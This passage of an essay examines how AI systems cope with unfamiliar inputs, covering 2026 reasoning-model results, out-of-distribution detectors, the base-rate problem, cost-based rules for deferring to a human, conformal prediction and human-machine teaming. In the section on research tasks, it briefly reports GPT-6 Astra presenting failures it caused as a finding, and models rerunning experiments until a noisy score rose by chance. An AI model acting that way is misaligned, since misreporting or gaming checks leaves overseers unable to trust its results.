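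Results from late 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that moderate shifts away from the training data generally cause step-by-step reasoning to fail. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires a model to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve tasks in them.

### Proofs that were in no training set

Mathematics provides more striking evidence. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a computer-checked proof by one of its models concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A few days earlier, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) had described a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture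 about quantum computing within three days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

No training set contained these proofs, because nobody had found them, so the models must have done more than reproduce their training data. But a new problem can still resemble that data. A new proof may consist largely of known definitions, theorems and techniques in an order that nobody has tried. The models' training data covers those parts thoroughly and, unlike the training data in the letter world, combines them in many ways. It is too early to know how much of the Yang–Mills proof fits this description, since OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written version by the time of Linford's report.

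Mathematics has another advantage, which is that a program can check the answer. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of writing a correct proof, and the checker rejects every incorrect one. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of having at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

Without a checker, the user would have no easy way to find the roughly five correct candidates among the 5,000. A model can be wrong nearly every time on an unfamiliar problem and still solve it if a checker can pick out the correct answers.

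When a program can check answers, developers can also have a model attempt many problems and train it on the attempts that pass. The training data then includes solutions that no person wrote. This resembles DAgger, except that a program replaces the expert and can label millions of attempts. As these solutions make up more of the training data, similarity to human writing becomes a worse guide to what the model can do.

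A car facing a police officer at a red light gets only one attempt to interpret the officer's gesture, and no program can confirm that it has understood the gesture before it acts.

### Research tasks that are harder to check

The same generation of models has done less well on tasks where success is harder to check. The research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

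*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that, in an earlier round in October, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

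Epoch has also tested whether models can come up with a research idea they have never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each and asked them to invent a better way of training language models. They compared the results with SDPO, a published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Sol achieved at most 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

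Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably did include the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, and Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation. Astra and Sol provide the closest thing here to a controlled comparison for frontier models, although Astra is also more capable in general. Familiarity with the paper did not guarantee a high score, since Fable 5.1 also seemed to remember it but abandoned SDPO after several poor results and gained little from the method it submitted.

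The test's numerical score gave the models only a noisy check on their own work. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Making thousands of attempts helps when a checker rejects every wrong answer, as a proof checker does, but when the check is unreliable, more attempts let more wrong answers pass by luck.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) used human judges. It gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. This evidence is limited because there were only two cases and the judges were assessing rival answers to questions they had already worked on.

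In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite the previous study in support, but it comes from their own evaluation project, CRUX, so the two sources are not independent. Another CRUX experiment also fits the contrast. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store with only one avoidable intervention by a person. The task is long and untidy, but it is verifiable because anyone can check whether the app is in the store.

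None of these studies measured how far the tasks were from the training data, and poor results don't always mean that a task was unfamiliar. Charts are common on the web, and Epoch supplied many examples of its own style, yet Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart. The models are also improving quickly. Epoch dropped a simpler chart-making task from its October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

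### What a measure of similarity would have to capture

The number of pixels that differ between two images is a poor measure of how similar they are. A traffic officer's beckoning hand and raised palm may differ in only a few hundred pixels, but they mean opposite things. Nearly every pixel changes when the same gesture is seen at dusk instead of noon, though its meaning stays the same. A useful measure of similarity would give most weight to the features that determine the right answer. It would also depend on which features the particular network uses. If a network has learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, an X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital in Indiana is far from its training data, even if a radiologist would see nothing unusual about it.

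Similarity to the nearest training example is not enough to predict performance. By that measure, the CLIP training data was as far from the test sketches as ImageNet is, but the millions of other drawings in it still made a large difference to performance. A better measure would have to reflect how well the data covers a whole kind of thing and how much the network has learned from related kinds.

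Performance is hardest to predict from similarity to the training data when a task combines familiar parts in a new way. Small models failed almost every time at "move, then move", which was made entirely of familiar operations, while much larger models have proved theorems by combining familiar ideas in new ways. Predicting performance therefore requires knowing how well the network recombines what it has learned, as well as how far the input is from the training examples. For tasks like proofs, the model's own checked practice solutions would also have to count as training data.

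Researchers can test any proposed measure as the CLIP team did, by deleting the training data it ranks as closest to the test data, retraining, and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from deleting the same amount of data at random. This is too expensive for the largest models, so most of the evidence will come from smaller ones. To help the car at the junction, the measure must also work on a single scene, within a fraction of a second, and without being given the correct answer.

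## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and deciding when to ask

OOD detection attempts to build such a measure by giving each input a score for how unusual it is. When the score exceeds a threshold, the system can stop, fall back on something simpler or ask a person. Engineers seldom have examples of the events they want to catch, so they usually set the threshold using ordinary data alone, often so that the detector flags 5% of ordinary inputs.

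### Four ways to score an input

The score that takes the least computation is the network's own confidence. The detector flags an input if even the most probable class has a low probability. A car that rates a junction 55% "go" and 45% "stop" would ask for help, and one that rates it 99% "go" would drive on. But Hein and colleagues proved that many networks can become nearly certain about inputs far from their training data, so the detector can miss unfamiliar inputs.

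Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers into which it converts an input before its final layer. They measure how far the new input's features lie from those of the training examples. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, describe a widely used version, the Mahalanobis distance:

score = smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

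Here z is the new input's features, μ_c is the average features of class c, and Σ is a matrix of how much the features normally vary around those averages. A deviation counts for less in directions where the training examples vary a lot. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 5 and 1. An input 5 units from the nearest average along the first feature scores (5/5)² = 1, while an input 5 units away along the second scores (5/1)² = 25.

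A detector can also run several networks and flag inputs on which they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks that differ only in their random seed tend to behave alike on familiar data and less alike elsewhere. Checking for disagreement separates two kinds of doubt that a single confidence score mixes up. If a van half hides the traffic light and every network gives "go" a 50% chance, the scene is ambiguous but may be familiar. If half the networks give "go" 100% and the other half 0%, the average is still 50%, but the training data evidently didn't determine the answer.

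The remaining approach uses a model that has learned what ordinary inputs look like. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It does this well for images like those in its training data, so a poor copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Similarly, a robot can predict what its cameras will show next and compare the prediction with the actual images.

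### Near and far novelty

Researchers call unfamiliar inputs "near" if they are only slightly unlike the training data and "far" if they are very unlike it. They usually score a detector by its AUC, which here is the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports these results for a method built on models like CLIP:

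| Familiar images | Near novelty | Far novelty |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.2% (NINCO, a hand-picked set of difficult images) | 96.7% (textures) |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.2% (CIFAR-10) | 99.97% (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.8% (CIFAR-100) | 100% (handwritten digits) |

With an AUC of 84%, the detector ranks about one pair in six the wrong way round. For ImageNet, the gap between near and far test sets is partly a result of how the benchmark sorts them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the benchmark sorts them by how hard they are to detect, not strictly by how similar they are to ImageNet. For the two CIFAR collections of small photographs, the benchmark does sort by similarity, and the gap is still clear.

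A good result on photographs says little about other kinds of image. Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 detectors in three domains, averaging over near and far novelty. These are four of them:

| Detector | Natural photographs | Medical images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 81% | 58% | 73% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81% | 84% | 95% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 86% | 76% | 92% |
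| PRISM, the researchers' own method | 90% | 95% | 97% |

On videos from inside the body and on images of wheat grains, the confidence score had an AUC of 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The networks were generally more confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. PRISM does better partly because it combines features from several depths of the network. The most useful depth varies from task to task. An older method that tunes the weight of each layer on sample unfamiliar images reached 98% on the medical images but only 54% on ImageNet.

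Cars face a harder problem because they first have to notice that there is an object. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) tested YOLOv8, a network that draws boxes around objects, on kinds of object missing from its training data. Using its confidence score, YOLOv8 picked out 11.0% of the unknown objects that were similar to its training classes and 5.7% of those that were less similar. Less similar objects are usually easier to recognise as unfamiliar. The opposite happened here, probably because a network that has learned to ignore the background treats a very strange object as background.

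### Why every detector has blind spots

No detector can work against every possible novelty. Suppose each input has a single feature, and for ordinary inputs it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two detectors below each flag 5% of ordinary inputs. The table shows how much they catch of three kinds of novelty, the first two of which follow bell curves of the same width:

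| Detector | Novelty centred on +2 | Novelty centred on −2 | Novelty packed tightly around 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags values above 1.64 | 64% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Flags values beyond ±1.96 | 52% | 52% | 0% |

The ideal score for detecting novelty is an input's probability among novel inputs divided by its probability among ordinary ones, a ratio Zhang and Wischik defend as the principled choice in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. But nobody can compute it without assuming something about what novel inputs will look like. For example, flagging high values is the best possible policy if novel inputs lie around +2, but almost useless if they lie around −2. Whatever range of inputs a detector lets through, some kind of novelty could fall entirely inside it.

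*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical case. The researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions from clean photographs, then tested whether detectors flagged ink marks on the skin. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUC for red ink, which resembles the colour of a lesion, than for black ink, which doesn't. Most of the 40 detection methods did worse on marks that looked unlike the part of the image that mattered for the task. The researchers also recoloured objects in the photographs to rule out other differences between the images as the cause. They suggest that colour varies a lot in the training images, so the Mahalanobis formula gives it little weight, as it did the feature with a standard deviation of 5 in the example above.

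### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas won't fix detectors built on ordinary classifiers. These detectors are meant to identify inputs from outside the training distribution, but they rely on confidence, which measures how sure the network is about which known class to choose, or feature distance, which measures how unusual the input is in the features that separate those classes. Either measure can be normal for something completely new.

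For instance, the researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 54%, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. The opposite mistake is also common. ImageNet pictures that show several objects get low confidence even though they are ordinary, and confidence-based scores barely separated them from unfamiliar pictures. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images, these scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

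Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies:

- **Several models:** as the amount of training data grows, the models agree more and more, although unfamiliar inputs are no less unfamiliar than before.
- **An "anything else" class:** a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice.
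- **Training the network to be unsure about sample outliers:** this improved detection on most tests but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- **Modelling how probable each input is:** a model that fitted the ordinary data worse could be better at detecting novelty.

To estimate how well any detector could do, they trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest model they tried, the classifier left what they call an irreducible error of more than 5% on a difficult ImageNet test.

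Later work mostly qualifies this argument. The estimate of irreducible error uses features from near the end of the network, so it doesn't rule out detectors like PRISM that also use earlier layers. PRISM's results on medical images suggest that those layers can hold a lot of information that other detectors discard. But on ImageNet, which Li and colleagues used for most of their tests, PRISM's AUC was 90.0%, against 89.9% for the best older method. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) supports the claim that a network trained on one narrow kind of data discards the features needed to detect another kind, but reports that adding features from a broadly pretrained model solves this.

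Some apparent failures also come from badly built tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUC of 0.326 on scanned documents to a mistake in the benchmark, which treated memos as unfamiliar although the network had trained on them. Removing memos from the training data and retraining the network raised the AUC to 0.911. The corrected tests still showed the gap that Li and colleagues describe. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the novelty could separate it well, with an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00, so the information was there. Detectors without such examples did worse because they could not identify which part of that information mattered.

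*Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) proposed changing the goal from detecting unfamiliar inputs to rejecting inputs that the deployed model handles badly, whether or not they are unfamiliar. This is closer to what a self-driving car needs when deciding whether to ask for help.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A car may drive safely past an animal it has never encountered and still miss a pedestrian on an ordinary street, so detecting unfamiliar scenes is not enough to predict failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether three out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors could identify photographs in which YOLOv8 had missed a person. On familiar kinds of photograph, their AUCs were between 52.5% and 54.3%. A monitor trained on labelled examples of YOLOv8's successes and failures reached 92.9%. It compares YOLOv8's features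 with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and treats a mismatch as a warning.

With the monitor set to raise a false alarm on 5% of images, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that passed, compared with 64.3% across all images. On cartoons, sketches, tattoos and other unfamiliar material, the share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar material too, which contradicts its results table. Learning to predict failures works much better than looking for novelty, but distribution shift also weakens the failure predictor.

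Shin and Kim (2026) report in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are consistently worse than plain confidence at predicting a classifier's mistakes. But confidence also misses useful information. In one standard network with 768 features, the top probability at any given input responds to small changes in only one direction. It stays almost the same under small changes in the other 767, even if those changes would reveal something odd. Shin and Kim recovered part of this information by also measuring how typical an input is of the class the network has chosen. The combination matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests, but the gains were small where confidence already worked well. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) recommends testing for mistakes on familiar inputs and for novelty together, since a deployed system will meet both.

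The network can misread a scene even when every score looks normal. Suppose it mistakes the officer at the red light for a pedestrian waiting to cross. Its confidence is high, and the officer's features are close to those of thousands of pedestrians in the training data. Other networks trained on the same data make the same mistake, and prediction error is low because the officer moves much like a pedestrian. The car therefore waits at the light without asking a human for help.

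### The base-rate problem

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if real novelty is rare enough. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these and flags 5% of ordinary inputs. In 10,000 inputs, it raises 0.95 correct alarms on average and about 500 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

0.95 / (0.95 + 500) ≈ 0.2%

If the car scores one scene per second, it raises an alarm about every 20 seconds. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so engineers can group alarms, or ignore those that last only a frame or two. This doesn't help with an odd but harmless sight that stays in view.

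For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs while flagging only about 1 in 10,500 ordinary ones. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more unfamiliar inputs. Benchmark AUCs are a poor guide to this trade-off because they summarise performance over all thresholds, and a car needs a threshold with extremely few false alarms. The 95% detection rate in the example is also high for near novelty. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the confidence-type scores that Li and colleagues tested caught less than 40% of unfamiliar images. With that detection rate, fewer than 0.08% of alarms in the example would be right.

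### When a request is worth its cost

A system that asks about everything could avoid many mistakes but would be of little use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language model that flags every unfamiliar legal question. A system should therefore decide whether to defer, meaning to pass the choice to a person, by weighing how much a request helps against the time and effort it takes.

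Let C be the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of asking. Let p be the chance that the system's own action is wrong, and h the chance that the person's answer is wrong. The expected costs are

acting alone: p · C

asking: c + h · C

Asking is cheaper when p · C is greater than c + h · C. Dividing by C gives

p > c/C + h

If the human is never wrong, h is zero and this becomes Chow's rule, named after the computer scientist C. K. Chow. If asking carries a penalty of 1, an error carries a penalty of 1,000 and the person is wrong 2% of the time, the threshold is 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the human's error rate, so halving that rate would lower the threshold to 1.1%, while removing the penalty for asking would lower it only to 2.0%.

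Suppose the car with the detector above always makes a mistake on truly unfamiliar inputs and never on ordinary ones. After an alarm, the chance of a mistake is about 0.2%, far below the 2.1% threshold, so under this rule the car should ignore the alarm. The average loss is 1.9 if the car acts alone and 21 if it asks, because the person introduces mistakes in cases the car would have handled correctly. Asking after an alarm would be worthwhile only if the detector flagged fewer than about 0.4% of ordinary inputs.

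But this calculation assumes that the person is wrong equally often in every case, and a person will hardly ever misread an ordinary green light. If the person errs on 2% of the truly unfamiliar scenes and never on the false alarms, the expected loss from asking is only about 1.04, and the car should ask after all. An average human error rate is therefore not enough to decide whether to ask.

Alarms that don't justify a call can still be useful, because the car can save the recordings for someone to label later.

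### Learning to defer

If both error rates depend on the input x, the rule becomes

ask when p(x) − h(x) > c/C

The decision to ask should depend on how much better a person would do on the particular input, not on how unsure the system is. If a car has a 30% chance of misreading a signal in low sun, and a remote assistant who sees the same glare through the same camera has the same chance, asking gains nothing. Asking is well worth it if the car has a 30% chance of misreading an officer and the assistant has a 1% chance.

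Learning to defer trains a system to make this comparison. Each training example comes with the right answer and the answer a person gave. The network gets an extra output, "defer". The loss is C if the network answers and is wrong, c if it defers and the person was right, and c + C if it defers and the person was wrong. A network that minimises the average loss follows the rule above. It can also concentrate on the cases it handles well, since it can leave the others to the person.

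That result holds only for the training distribution. In a new city, the network must extrapolate both its own chance of error and the person's. "Defer" is an output like any other, so the network can be completely confident when it wrongly decides not to defer. Rare events make this worse because the data will contain few or no human answers to them. The person's error rate may also change with workload or practice, even if the scenes stay the same.

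### Robots that ask when several options remain

Conformal prediction gives a set of options instead of a single answer, with a guarantee on how often the set includes the right one. A robot can use it to decide when to ask:

1. Collect n situations in which the right option is known, and for each one record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that option.
2. Sort these numbers and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the acceptable miss rate.
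3. In a new situation, keep every option for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the threshold.
4. If one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the old ones, its number is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The number therefore has at least a 1 − α chance of being among the k smallest, and when it is, the set contains the right option.

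With 99 past situations and a miss rate of 10%, k is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest number is 0.85. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. At a junction where the model gives 60% to "go", 30% to "wait" and 10% to "turn", two options remain and the robot asks. If the model gives 90% to "go", only that option remains and the robot goes. KnowNo, a system that researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applied this method to robots that follow written instructions. A language model proposes next steps, and the robot asks for help if more than one remains.

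The guarantee holds only on average over all situations. If it permits misses in 10% of situations and the robot acts alone in 20%, all the misses could occur when the robot acts alone, making half of its independent actions wrong. If an officer appears at 1 junction in 10,000, the robot could misread every officer without breaking the guarantee. Under distribution shift, even the average can fail. When new situations are harder than the old ones, the right option tends to get a lower probability than before and drop out of the set more often than the guarantee allows.

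Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction for a simpler purpose, an alarm, in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. Their two-armed robot plugs in cables in a data centre, and its main failure is dropping one. They trained a model on normal runs to predict what the robot's gripper cameras and joint sensors would record next. The alarm goes off if the model's uncertainty, or another score, rises above a threshold meant to let 85% of normal runs pass:

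| Score | Failures caught | Normal runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the prediction | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| Error of the prediction | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 45.8% | 80.6% |

The test had only nine failures and seven normal runs, although the researchers repeated it with 32 different splits of the normal runs. A technician was steering the robot remotely, so the results don't show how well the alarm would work on a robot acting alone. In one recorded failure, the uncertainty rose quickly before the cable fell, which might have left time to call for help.

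The small number of normal runs also limits the guarantee. If the threshold is the highest score among seven normal runs, the next normal run has a 1 in 8 chance of exceeding it, and no threshold based on seven runs can guarantee a lower false-alarm rate. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 normal runs, all from the conditions in which the robot will work. Ward and colleagues point out that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot alter those conditions, and that a harmless change in background colour could set off the alarm. Over a long deployment, engineers would have to keep collecting normal runs and resetting the threshold.

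## The arguments for keeping people in the decision loop

A machine that can detect when to defer to a person will produce better decisions only if that person is likely to do better than the machine. There are several reasons to think people will, at least in unusual situations. Another reason to involve a person, even one who won't do better, is that someone has to answer for the result.

### Reasoning from general knowledge

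Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, has spent years on the question of which tasks to give to machines. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, started from a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who divided behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge, and added expertise as a fourth level. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, applied the scheme to driving:

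| Behaviour | What it involves | Example | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Correcting small errors almost automatically | Staying in lane | A machine, if its sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Choosing and following a stored procedure | Stopping at a stop sign | Possibly a machine, if the rules are well tested |
| Knowledge | Using a mental model to form a plan | Recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves | A person, with a machine to organise the information |
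| Expertise | Judging a situation with many unknowns | Several signs that contradict each other | A person, with a machine as a teammate |

Uncertainty increases down the table. The levels overlap, and a task can move between them. Staying in lane, for example, is a skill until snow covers the markings and the driver has to infer where they are. Cummings calls this top-down reasoning, in which expectations fill in what the senses don't supply. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture from sensor data alone. Her strongest claim, made in 2021, is that machine learning fundamentally lacks top-down reasoning. If she is right, collecting more pictures of snowy roads and signs obscured by leaves will not supply that ability.

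Suppose the street ahead of a car is blocked. Keeping in lane on the approach is a skill, and obeying the traffic light means following a rule. Finding another route also mostly means following rules, although Cummings points out that a route planner may have no information about an accident or bad weather on the way. But the right response depends on why the street is blocked. A delivery van with its hazard lights on will probably move in a minute, but a fire hose won't, and the car shouldn't drive over it even if there is room. A driver who has never seen a fire hose on the road can still work this out from what they know about fires.

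Cummings gives a real example in which a lorry reversed slowly to get more room and a driverless shuttle behind it failed to give way. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have, but the shuttle had no rule for this. The shuttle also could not drive in reverse, so better reasoning alone would not have let it back away.

The example of the officer at the red light has the same ambiguity. Cummings wrote in 2014 that following a traffic officer's gestures was extremely difficult for a driverless car, but she blamed immature computer vision. Better cameras and more data could solve that problem, but they would not necessarily enable the car to respond correctly when an officer's signals make no sense, because that takes some idea of what the officer is trying to achieve.

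### What reasoning models have done to the boundary

In 2014 Cummings wrote that knowledge-based reasoning was beyond computers "for now". In 2021 she thought that machine learning would not, for the foreseeable future, be able to devise even simple alternative plans. Large reasoning models have since made both judgements out of date. They learn from text as well as pictures, and that text includes a great deal about fires, deliveries and police officers.

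They can also build a model of something new. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played games without being given the rules. It inferred the rules, recorded them in its own shorthand, tracked the objects and planned sequences of moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got earlier models to write each game's mechanism as a program, test its predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. This is close to Rasmussen's definition of knowledge-based behaviour. Rasmussen's scheme is still a good description of how tasks differ, but engineers can no longer use it to identify which tasks a machine can't do.

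Cummings now stresses unreliability rather than an inability to reason. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), she objects that a language model can give different answers to the same question, and that doctors, transport engineers and the military underestimate how often an answer will be wrong. Much of this variation comes from a random choice among likely words, which engineers can largely switch off. But even a model that always gives the same answer to the same picture may change its answer when the picture changes slightly, and no two street scenes are identical, so her objection still holds.

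At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres a second, which leaves little time for a long chain of reasoning. At a blocked road the car has usually stopped, so there is time for a model to reason for a minute, which is as long as a remote assistant needs. Reasoning models therefore compete with people most directly in the cases for which companies now keep people on call.

### People and models on unfamiliar material

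Tests of vision once clearly supported the idea that people cope with novelty better than neural networks do. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and three standard networks the same blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded photographs. People did better with nearly all the distortions. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind, but generalised very poorly to others.

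Three years later the gap had mostly closed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), also by Geirhos and colleagues, compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, and the best networks beat people on most of them. Many of the best had learned from far more images than the older networks had. The comparison put people at a slight disadvantage because they saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so it measured quick recognition rather than what they could work out with more time.

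ARC-AGI-3 tests the working-out, because its players get no instructions. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve all of the games and the best AI systems scored below 1%. By July the best verified score was still only 7.78%, according to Zeng and colleagues. These are the scores since then, from ARC Prize for September and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, for December:

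| Model | Same setup for all developers | Setup using the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not given |

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human score of 100% means at least two people solved each game, usually out of about ten who tried. Across the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A model scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the median person who completed that level. With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that person on 96% of levels, so it is much better at these games than a typical member of the public.

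The scores depend heavily on the software around the model. On its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the common setup and 98.0% when it could retain its hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model. A high score is therefore evidence of how a model performs in a particular setup, and the setup on a car's computer may be much worse.

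ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The games also let the player learn by trial and error, which a self-driving car facing a police officer can't safely do. People no longer beat machines at every new task, but they may still do better when the situation is open-ended and a wrong guess can hurt someone.

### The landing on the Hudson

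In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after it took off from New York. The captain judged that the aircraft would not reach an airport and landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Cummings uses the decision as her example of knowledge-based behaviour. The captain had no procedure for deciding whether to try for a runway, so he had to imagine how each option would turn out.

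The aircraft's computers helped a great deal with the landing. Cummings writes that after a complete engine failure, the Airbus A320 trims itself, computes the best gliding speed and adjusts its pitch, which is difficult for a pilot to do by hand. The landing is therefore better evidence for people working with automation than for people replacing it.

Less than five months later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that could still fly. All 228 people on board died. Cummings attributes the crash to pilots who lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope with the uncertainty.

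A single success proves that a person can sometimes rescue such a situation, but it is very weak evidence of how often. After one success in one attempt, we can reject only success rates below 5% with 95% confidence. With one success and one failure, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. Even these figures overstate what we can infer, because the flights are famous for how they ended and so aren't a random sample. To show that a person should have the final say, we would also need to know what a computer would have done with the same information.

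Another difficulty in relying on experts is that good automation leaves people fewer chances to become experts. Cummings argues that pilots gain expertise by dealing with failures rather than by flying thousands of uneventful hours. According to GeekWire, she told an audience in 2017 that people step in for only three to seven minutes of a normal flight.

### When two judges fail together

A person can be useful without being more accurate than the machine if the two make different mistakes. Cummings argues that a person and a computer together are far more powerful than either alone, especially under uncertainty. She cites a study in which one operator supervised several search robots, and results were up to 50% better when the operator coached the automation than when it was left alone. She also cites a 2005 chess contest in which two novices with three computers beat grandmasters who had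 one computer each. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, so the benefit of teaming people with machines can disappear as the machines improve.

Suppose a car and a remote assistant each judge the same 10,000 unusual junctions, and each gets 5% of them wrong. If their errors are independent, the expected results are these:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
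| **Car right** | 9,025 | 475 |
| **Car wrong** | 475 | 25 |

If they tend to find the same junctions difficult, the results might be these instead:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Car right** | 9,400 | 100 |
| **Car wrong** | 100 | 400 |

The car and the person are each 95% accurate in both tables. But if the car stays put whenever they disagree, it makes a wrong move at no more than 25 junctions in the first case and 400 in the second. Independence also means that they disagree 950 times instead of 200. The rule for disagreements matters just as much. If the person always overrules the car, there are 500 errors in both cases, the same as if the person had decided alone.

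When both have an error rate p, and r is the correlation between their errors,

chance that both are wrong = p² + r · p · (1 − p)

With p = 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the number of shared errors from 25 to about 73. Correlations like this arise easily. Suppose 1,000 of the junctions are in thick fog, where the car and the person each guess wrong half the time, and neither makes mistakes anywhere else. Even if their guesses in the fog are independent, they will both be wrong at about 250 junctions.

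There is some evidence that people and networks fail differently. In their 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks tended to get the same images wrong as one another, even when they had been trained quite differently, while people got different images wrong. This is a reason to choose a person rather than another similar network as the second judge. But the people in that study looked at the images for themselves. A remote assistant sees the street through the car's cameras, and one who is asked to approve the car's plan already knows how the car has interpreted the scene. The assistant's judgement would be more independent if they were asked what was happening before they saw the car's answer.

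### Someone to answer for the decision

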